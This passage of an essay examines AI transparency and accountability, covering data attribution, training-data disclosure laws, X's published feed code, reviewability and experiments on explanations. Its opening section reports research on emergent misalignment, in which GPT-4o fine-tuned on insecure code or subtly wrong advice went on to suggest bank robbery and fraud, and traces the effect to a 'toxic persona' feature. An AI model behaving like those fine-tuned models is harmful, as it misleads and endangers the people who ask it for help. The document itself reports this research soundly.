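People can sometimes see what is wrong with training data without being able to tell how widely it will affect the model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

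*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 test questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, even though a reader would be more likely to judge them harmless.

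The proportion of bad data does not determine the outcome either. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, 25% bad answers were enough to cause misalignment in the case of health advice, but insecure code took 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad advice half and half with ordinary conversations, and only one of its six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for a model trained on medical data, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. These studies used different models and tests, so their rates are not directly comparable, but nobody could have predicted them by reading the training data.

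To find out why the effect spreads, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They found a pattern that they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this pattern is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed those answers. They propose that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. These characters would give dangerous car advice, so training on that advice strengthens the whole character, including its tendency to suggest bank robbery.

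If this explanation is right, much of the reason for the bank robbery lies in text the model learned from long before it saw the car dataset, and in how the model came to represent that text. The internal pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the models still scored 0% for misalignment, so it gave an earlier warning than the test questions did. Only 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that the insecure code had caused.

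Wang and colleagues also produced the effect using rewards. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers, and another model gave higher scores to inaccurate ones, so there was no set of bad answers to publish before training began. A reader would have learned more from the scoring instructions than from the questions.

### What published data can show

Disclosure is still useful despite these experiments. If a lender trained its model on very few applicants from one part of the country, anyone with the data can count them. Authors can search training data for their books, and patients can search it for their medical records. Published data can also confirm an explanation someone reached by other means, as Anthropic's own data did with the Russian replies.

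Researchers have also developed methods, known as data attribution, for tracing an output back to the examples that caused it. They ask how the output would have changed if a given example had been missing. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train again, which costs far too much to do for every example in a large model's data. So most methods use an estimate. Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it is not, and let f(w) be the trained model's error on the output in question. The influence of example i is the rate at which f changes as wᵢ increases from 1. Then, for any set S of examples:

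change in f from removing S ≈ −(sum of the influences of the examples in S)

If three examples have influences of −0.02, −0.01 and 0.005, removing all three should raise the error by about 0.025. The formula adds the influences, so it leaves out any effect the examples have only in combination.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated these influences exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They then retrained Gemma-2B, a small language model, without random samples of 1% of its training data. Their predictions of the retrained model's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual errors, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

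This result is impressive, but it has limits. Ilyas and Engstrom kept everything random about training fixed, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Normally, two training runs on the same data produce two different models, and no method can trace that difference to the data. Their method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in how much each example counts, and many standard procedures do not. Explaining each output also takes a separate pass back through the whole of training. Chen and colleagues found a way for many outputs to share passes, with some loss of accuracy, but the language model they tested it on had only 92 million weights.

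Researchers therefore often use approximations that take less computation, but these can miss most of the sources of a fact that appears in many documents, as most real facts do. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so that they knew which documents each fact came from. When each fact appeared in only one document, a well-known method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught the same fact in different words, it recovered less than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A plain keyword search did well in both cases, largely because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

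Yu and colleagues found two reasons why the methods miss correct documents. Only a few words in a document convey the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect. The usual measure of error also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the correct word probability p, the usual measure multiplies that word's contribution by 1 − p relative to the alternative they recommend, so at p = 0.99 the contribution is a hundred times smaller. Switching to the alternative and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

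They also tried the new measure on an older test of factual knowledge. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and checked how much its accuracy dropped. A larger drop means the method had found documents that mattered. With TRAK, the drop grew from 8% to 40%. EK-FAC did best, and its drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) set a task closer to an auditor's. They trained nine language models on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles, asked questions about them, often in disguised or roundabout wording, and tried to identify the article behind each answer. Their best method put a correct source among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. An auditor who checked all ten would still miss the source in almost half of cases, even though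 the collection is tiny compared with a real model's training data. The method also looks for documents that support the answer, which need not be the ones that caused it.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that what attribution distinctively offers is explanation. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested how far that goes with emergent misalignment. They trained a model called OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each choice:

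| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most estimated influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least estimated influence | Almost 55% |

So the estimates did identify examples that mattered more than others. But removing 20% of the bad advice could leave the model more misaligned than before, which no one would expect from reading the advice. Removing the examples that a separate safety filter rated most harmful made no significant difference.

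The influential examples also varied from model to model. For advice about cars, the correlation between two models' rankings of the examples was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. Paulo and colleagues found that the influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence. They concluded that they had no convincing account of why these examples matter. A list of influential examples is therefore useful evidence, but no one could yet present it to a court as the reason for a model's behaviour.

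### What the law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must list their main data collections and give an overview of the data, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority. They do not have to publish the data itself. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says the template is mandatory and is meant to support the enforcement of copyright and data protection law.

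Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives 2 August 2025 as the date the template took effect for new models. Providers of models already on the market have a grace period until 2 August 2027, so in late 2026 some widely used older models may still lack a summary.

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 and requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data that covers 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). These include where the data came from, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). Sokhansanj (2026),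 in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face".

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training data law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that this decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling before the end of 2026. Its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies working to comply.

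Both laws can help a novelist find out whether a company trained on pirated books, or help a regulator look for personal data. Neither requires information that would explain a particular output. For example, an accurate summary could describe Wang and colleagues' car dataset as 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about car maintenance, and the dataset that taught a model to prefer wolves as lists of three-digit numbers written by a language model.

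## Whether disclosure makes anyone answerable

California and the European Union now require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but neither can make anyone read them. Someone has to, because accountability in Bovens's sense involves a forum that questions an organisation, judges its answers and can make it face consequences. Getting there from a published document takes five steps:

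1. The organisation releases the information.
2. Someone reads it.
3. The reader understands it.
4. The reader judges the conduct by some standard.
5. Someone can impose a consequence.

Calls to publish an algorithm's code deal only with the release, and everything after it can still go wrong.

### Where the steps fail

Sometimes an organisation discloses nothing. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. Officials showed the students no evidence and did not explain how they were using the tool. In other cases there is nothing to release because the people running a system never thought to record what a reviewer would later need, which Cobbe and colleagues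 call unwitting opacity. An organisation can also release so much that nobody finds the part that matters.

Even a complete, well-organized release may go unread. The UK government made its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions, open source so that anyone could examine it. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) report that, according to the model's developers, very few people looked at the documentation. The developers also felt that openness had made people less inclined to contest the results. This is only their impression, and nobody compared the model with a closed one, but it is plausible because people may take "open source" to mean that somebody else has checked the model.

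Flaws in public code often go unnoticed. In 2011 a security flaw, later named Heartbleed, entered OpenSSL, public code that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. Nobody found it for two and a half years, although thousands of experts worked with the code regularly. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, based on remarks the researcher danah boyd prepared for a 2016 event at the European Parliament, uses the case to argue that public code does little for accountability. OpenSSL was a favourable case for public scrutiny, since everyone agreed on what the code was supposed to do.

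Readers may also fail to understand what they read, as Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), a widely cited critique of transparency. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), two of its objections are that people who ask for transparency confuse seeing a system with knowing it, and that they assume the system won't change while they look.

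A system's own developers can have the same trouble. One developer of Pensim2, a British government pensions model, could follow how the spreadsheets applied each parameter but had "no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place". The US Congressional Budget Office was well placed to review Pensim2 because it used a similar model, but Kemper and Kolkman think this also makes such a reviewer unlikely to ask whether it was the right kind of model.

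A reader who understands the system still needs a standard to judge it by. Cobbe and colleagues recall a dispute over a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black people medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. Both statements can be true, as these invented figures for two groups of 100 people show:

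| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend (60%) | 30 | 12 |
| Rated low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Rated low risk and reoffend (20%) | 10 | 16 |
| Do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Do not reoffend but had a high rating | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

People with a high rating are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, yet people in group A who do not reoffend are three times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. An imperfect tool of this kind can't avoid such a gap if the groups reoffend at different rates and each rating has to mean the same thing in both. With full disclosure, anyone could calculate both figures, but people would still have to decide which of them matters for fairness.

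Finally, someone has to be able to act on the judgment. Pamuk, crediting Ananny and Crawford, points out that transparency can achieve little if citizens cannot sanction officials. Foreign students who lose their visas, for example, can't vote against the government that revoked them.

British school leavers were in a stronger position in 2020. The government had cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of the pandemic. Its exam regulator predicted grades with an algorithm that used each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with past averages. After protests, the head of the regulator and the education department's most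 senior civil servant left their posts.

Pamuk gives much of the credit for this to the government's explanation, because it let the public trace the results to particular choices. The explanation probably helped, but the algorithm was a written formula, not a learned model, and students across the country could see the damage in their own grades. Many of them would surely have protested without any explanation.

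### What to release, and to whom

De Laat started from the position that organisations should publish everything, including the data, the model and how they use it, and then tested this against four objections. None of them applies to websites that rank hotels by customers' reviews. The reviews are already public, the formula is a simple weighted sum, visitors trust an open ranking more, and an owner who cleans the rooms to raise the hotel's ranking has also made the hotel better. The objections begin to matter for a lender's model, because it relies on indirect signs, such as a record of credit card use, that only tend to go with repayment.

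The first is privacy. Anyone who obtained the training data could use it for other purposes or sell it. De Laat would therefore show whole datasets only to oversight bodies and let individuals inspect their own entries.

The second is gaming. Tax evaders could stop making large charitable donations if they learned that these attract an audit. Researchers were working on models that adapt to such tricks, but de Laat thought that, for now, only keeping the model from the public would work dependably. Publication could also stigmatise people, for example by revealing that a model treats membership of an ethnic group as a warning sign.

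Companies also object that they would lose their competitive advantage. De Laat notes that open-source software firms survive, but sees little prospect of persuading other companies to follow them. De Laat proposes that oversight bodies inspect these companies' models under a duty of secrecy.

Unlike the objections that disclosure would do harm, the objection from inherent opacity is that it would achieve little. Many models combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees, so nobody can point to a single tree that decided a case. De Laat proposes using models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate, or developing ways to interpret the others afterwards.

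De Laat concludes that oversight bodies should see everything, that people should get a full explanation of decisions about them, and that the general public should not normally have full access. This deals reasonably well with privacy, gaming and competition, but does much less about opacity. Inspectors with complete access to a large network see the same billions of unlabelled numbers as its developers, and they can't ensure that a refused applicant gets a full explanation if nobody has one.

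*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* also favours giving different audiences different information, but is much more suspicious of the case for secrecy. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another party acts, and that other party is (confusingly, here) called the agent. The article treats the public as the principal of any agency or company that makes decisions affecting people's rights. Such decision-makers may cut corners and then cite gaming or trade secrets to avoid scrutiny. It argues that gaming is a serious threat only if four conditions hold:

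- The criteria match what the decision-maker really cares about loosely enough to leave room for tricks.
- The disclosed information concerns something people can change.
- Changing it costs them less than they gain.
- The change improves their score without making them any more eligible.

Someone who cancels a credit card only to please a lender's model may meet all four conditions, but someone who pays off a debt does not meet the last, because they have become a less risky borrower. Applicants can't change their age, or the lender's choice of training data or objective, to game the model. Trade secrecy is similarly overused, according to the article. For example, if a government pays a company to build a custom system, the contract covers the cost of innovation, so the company does not need secrecy to recover it.

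The article proposes that decision-makers begin by publishing an error profile, which shows how often a system makes each type of mistake and how the mistakes fall on different groups. Publishing this doesn't help applicants game the system or competitors copy it. Suppose a lender's model accepts 300 of every 1,000 applicants who will default, but refuses only 20 of every 1,000 who would repay. The lender evidently tolerates many bad loans, so it would be odd for it to say that it can't reveal its criteria because unreliable borrowers might get loans. Regulators could presume that something is wrong, ask the lender to justify the pattern, and order further disclosure if it can't.

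A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so part of its error profile must be an estimate. According to the article, anyone can still compare how many people in each group got loans, and a decision-maker with no error profile has failed a minimum standard. A harder problem is the article's assumption, made for the sake of argument, that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability. Kemper and Kolkman's examples give reason to doubt this.

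### The code behind the feed on X

On 20 January 2026 the social network X published code for its "For You" feed. Elon Musk had promised ten days earlier to release "all code used to determine what organic and advertising posts are recommended". PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, examined the release. In outline, the system builds a feed like this:

1. It gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches for other posts that seem to match the user's interests.
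2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and other ineligible material.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the user's history of likes, replies, shares and so on. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, from liking the post to reporting it.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
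5. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts those from accounts the user doesn't follow, and shows the posts with the highest scores.

The main calculation is therefore:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

The weights for unwelcome reactions, such as blocking the author, are negative. PPC Land found that X had published the structure of the system but not the numbers that make it work:

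| Published in January 2026 | Withheld in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Code that gathers, filters and sorts ordinary posts | Any account of how X ranks advertisements |
| The 15 actions that the network predicts | The weight of each action in the score |
| The design of the network | The trained network itself |
| The kinds of user history that the network reads | The training data, or even a sample of it |
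| A single finished version | The history of how the code developed |

The missing weights alone make it impossible to work out which of two posts would rank higher. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07. If replies have a weight of 10 instead, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34.

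Someone who knew the weights could explain the ranking in terms of the probabilities, but would then have to ask why the network predicted that this user would reply to post B. The answer depends on the user's history and on what the network learned from everyone else's. As boyd pointed out about Facebook in 2016, a personalised feed compares each user with others, so people can learn little from its code unless they also have the data, which the company could not publish without violating people's privacy.

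According to the documentation, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". If the old code had contained a rule that promoted videos, a reader could have found it and cited it as one reason why a video appeared. In the new system, any such preference would be somewhere in the trained network, so readers could learn less from the code about why a post appeared.

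If X runs the code it published, outsiders can still confirm that the network scores each post without regard to the others in the batch, that blocked accounts drop out before scoring, and that likely blocks and reports count against a post. They can also search for a written rule that favours a particular account, but even if they find none, the trained network may still favour that account. Without the network, they can't change one item in an invented user's history and see which posts move, which would be the equivalent of the experiments Déletang and colleagues ran in their mazes. They also can't confirm that X uses the published code, which the documentation calls "representative of the model used internally with the exception of specific scaling optimizations".

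Musk also promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. Readers could compare versions and notice a new filter or a new predicted action. But X can retrain the network on fresh data and alter everyone's feed without changing the code. Kemper and Kolkman had warned in general terms that a model in use today might be gone next week, which makes it hard to inspect.

X may have had a fair reason to withhold the weights, since people who knew that replies counted heavily could fill the site with posts designed to provoke replies. In de Laat's view, that risk is a reason to give the weights to an oversight body. X instead published what it chose. PPC Land, a trade publication, could point out what was missing, but X did not have to answer its questions.

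### Records instead of explanations

A forum may not need to understand the model to find fault with the people who use it. Cobbe and colleagues base their proposal, reviewability, on English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. Judges mostly ask whether a body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result, and public bodies have no general duty to give reasons.

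One rule is that a decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. To check this for a learned system, a reviewer can look at the factors its designers selected, the training data, the data entered in a particular case and the output that staff relied on. None of this involves following the calculations inside the model. Cobbe and colleagues don't suggest applying the legal standards of public bodies to private companies, but they think the same way of looking at a whole process would work for both. For a lender, their four stages might look like this:

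| Stage | What the lender records | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The purpose, risk assessments and contracts with suppliers | Whether anyone considered discrimination before buying the system |
| Model building | Where the data came from, what each measure stands in for, and test results | Whether the lender tested the model on people like the applicant |
| Decision-making | The data entered, the score, and what staff saw and did | Whether the lender used somebody else's missed payment |
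| Investigation | Audits, their findings and any repairs | Whether the lender ignored a known fault |

This is close to Kroll's advice to examine the choices of the people who build a system. It also follows Ananny and Crawford, whom Cobbe and colleagues quote on the need to hold systems accountable by looking across them rather than inside them. Both approaches suit many complaints. An applicant who lost a loan because of a clerical error needs the record of what the lender typed in, and even a perfect account of the network would not replace it. The records have to show what happened in practice, because staff often depart from written procedures.

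Other complaints concern the model itself. A record can show that the lender entered an applicant's postcode, but not whether the network used it as a stand-in for ethnicity.

Lenders can't solve this by recording everything. Cobbe and colleagues warn that huge stores of records would endanger privacy, attract police and surveillance agencies, and give reviewers more than they could use. They want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever is likely to need them. Someone therefore has to predict, before anything goes wrong, what a court or regulator will want to know. Cobbe and colleagues also accept that even good records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them.

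### Inspectors inside the company

Privileged access lets outside experts see what a company will not publish. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* suggests independent auditors, expert government agencies, and courts that restrict who may see the evidence. It warns that these intermediaries have interests of their own, so it matters who pays an auditor. They may also need to understand both machine learning and the field where an organisation uses it, such as lending or medicine, and few people do.

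Suppose a lender publishes a report claiming that its model works equally well for every ethnic group, and lets an auditor see all its test results. The auditor finds that the lender left out the tests in which the model did worst. No one could have discovered this from the report alone. But the auditor knows only what the tests measured, and may be no better able than the lender to explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

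What the public learns depends on the terms of access. The article suggests that companies could require outsiders to sign non-disclosure agreements, or could limit qualified researchers to certain kinds of test. Under such terms, an auditor might be allowed to publish a conclusion but not the results behind it, so everyone else would have to take the auditor's word. If the lender could also veto the auditor's report, the public might never hear about the missing tests.

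A court can take that choice away from the company. A judge can examine the evidence in private, or show it only to the other side's lawyers and experts, and then decide how much of it to release more widely.

Private auditors also can't impose most consequences. They can read, understand and judge what they find, and they can embarrass a company if their terms let them publish, but they can't fine the company or order it to withdraw a model. A regulator with the right legal powers could do both, and according to the article, expert agencies make the most sense for holding private companies to account.

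### Dependence on experts

Pamuk, who writes about governments, has a more basic objection to leaving oversight to experts. Technical disclosures are useless to most citizens until someone selects, simplifies and translates them. Officials often don't understand their own systems either, so they hire outside specialists, sometimes from the companies that built the systems. These unelected specialists gain power over officials and the public. They also have to decide what counts as bias or fairness, which is a political question. Disclosure may therefore make citizens more dependent on experts, even if it leaves them better informed.

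Pamuk's best example is a system that was unusually open. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the risk that a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, will suffer maltreatment, and call screeners use its score in deciding whether to send an investigator. The county published much of its data and its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe the screeners at work. Experts read all this and disagreed:

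- The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias.
- An evaluation that the county commissioned found no significant racial bias.
- Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, which were smaller in practice only because screeners distrusted the scores.
- Another critic argued that the tool discriminated against poor families and those already known to the child welfare system.

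The argument stayed largely among academics. In Pamuk's view, county officials should have defended their choices in public, where the families most affected could hear and challenge them.

Pamuk calls this a system-level justification. Officials would explain what they designed the system to achieve, how they trained it, and who gained or lost from it. For "Catch and Revoke", they would have to say how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, and how many mistaken revocations they would accept to avoid missing one real sympathiser. People can argue about such answers without knowing anything about neural networks. Pamuk also wants the public to judge the answers by political as well as legal standards, because the A-level algorithm broke no law and people still thought it unfair.

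This would be a real improvement on publishing code, but it would not tell an individual student why they lost a visa. Pamuk accepts that it also depends on an engaged public and effective ways to sanction officials. It would still require experts, though they would no longer have the right to the final say. Before officials in Allegheny County could tell a public meeting whether their tool had reduced racial bias, someone would have to work out which of the studies was right.

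## Explanations people can follow and explanations that are true

People at a public meeting can't argue about an official's explanation of a system unless they understand the explanation, and the argument isn't worth having if the explanation is false. Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation and whether it is true, and an explanation that passes one kind of test can fail the other. The results often surprise the people who wrote the explanations.

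### Testing whether people understand

The easiest way to find out whether an explanation is clear is to ask people, but they may think they understand it when they don't. A better test is to have them use the explanation to predict what the system will do, apply the system's rule to new cases, or work out where the system goes wrong.

Researchers have used such tests on AI agents. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people tried to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used an agent that had to gather ingredients to complete a recipe. People with no expertise in AI tried to identify what in the agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected.

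The idea of judging a learning system by what people can do with its explanations goes back at least to 1988, when the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe them as follows:

- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the system also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as written rules.
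- **Ultra-strong:** the system also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then does better than someone who studied only the data.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) classifies AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as only a weak learner by these criteria, along with most of modern machine learning. How well a system plays does not affect whether it meets the other two criteria. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the ultra-strong criterion makes explanation an empirical question, because only an experiment with people can show whether a system meets it.

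### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues ran what they call the first such demonstration. They based their definition of comprehensibility on school reading tests. A group of people studies a rule briefly, puts it away and then uses it to classify new cases. The rule's comprehensibility for that group is their average accuracy. A rule can therefore be highly comprehensible to programmers but barely comprehensible to everyone else.

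The 43 participants were cognitive science students who knew some logic programming. They worked on a made-up chemistry problem that was really a family tree with the names changed. The hidden rule had the same form as "X is a grandparent of Y", and a learning program called Metagol could find it from examples.

One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw Metagol's rule, their average on a similar test rose to 5.24.

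They might have improved just because they had practised. But the remaining 21 students, who did an unrelated task first and then went straight to the rule, averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant. Later studies by some of the same researchers measure the benefit of an explanation like this:

benefit = average score with the machine's explanation − average score after studying only the examples

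The difference between the two groups is 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions out of 7. The researchers left out the student who found the rule and got full marks. Including that student would reduce the benefit to about 2.3, which is still large.

The conditions were nearly ideal, because the rule was only a few lines long and the students had learned to read the language it was written in. A refused loan applicant usually has no such training, and the lender's network may not contain such a rule.

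In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students short programs that defined family relationships and asked what each program described. Students who recognised the "ancestor" program answered an average of 5.75 of 7 questions about it correctly, compared with 3.08 for those who gave it a wrong name. But asking students to think of a name before answering the questions did not help, so naming a concept seems to reflect understanding more than produce it.

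### When explanations do not help

An explanation can also leave people worse off. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people simple two-player games using rules that a machine had learned. The rules helped when they fell within a "cognitive window", a limit on how much people can take in and use. People given rules outside it did significantly worse than those who had learned without help.

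In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a strategy for finding the faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four to check, while a test that splits them one and seven usually leaves seven.

A program learned the strategy, and language models turned it into plain English. Three language models then graded the explanations, including two that had written some of them. The model-written explanations got higher grades than those from hand-written templates, including templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. But when the researchers checked the top-rated explanations before showing any to participants, they found that some contained a critical error because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

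The main analysis covered 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also got explanations written by language models, and 42 got short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems. Among the 56 people who had done well at the start, the experts' explanations improved scores on circuits, but the language models' did not. Ai and colleagues call this last result exploratory, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

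They suggest that the language models' explanations were too long for the task, and the graders did not penalise this. A company that used language models to check its explanations to customers would have approved these, even though they taught people nothing the researchers could measure.

### Seeing the formula for an apartment's price

If explanations can be too long, a short formula should do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model. In its simplest version, the model was:

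predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight. They chose apartments for which the two-fact and eight-fact versions almost always gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

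In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict (t = −12.06, where values beyond about ±2 are significant). They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact version, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely (p = 0.5), even though on ordinary apartments people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it.

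The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and takes no account of the single bedroom. People who saw the formula could work this out, yet they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the price |
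|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, since a warning removed the harm. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight parts of the longer formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments.

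The formula did help the researchers, who noticed from reading it that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments around that fault. An auditor looking for faults is in much the same position as the researchers, while a loan officer working through a pile of applications is closer to the participants.

A test of one ability may also be weak evidence about another. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to pick the more accurate of two models. The simplest type of explanation worked best, but the number of facts in it made no detectable difference. People in the apartment study could predict a visible model's output more easily when it used fewer facts, but that doesn't mean they would have been better at judging whether the model was good.

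### Teaching chess grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and no one can write what it learned as a formula. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from its network and teach them to people.

They began with positions where AlphaZero had considered several lines of play and preferred one. Call the network's internal numbers after t moves of the preferred line z⁺ₜ, and the numbers at the same point in a worse line z⁻ₜ. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that:

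v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching internal number and adding up the results. So v measures something that the preferred line has at least as much of as the worse line the whole way through. Schut and colleagues treated each such list as a possible concept. (They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.)

To find the concepts worth teaching, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the remainder because these were no easier to construct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and so were probably not new to people.

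Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
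| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

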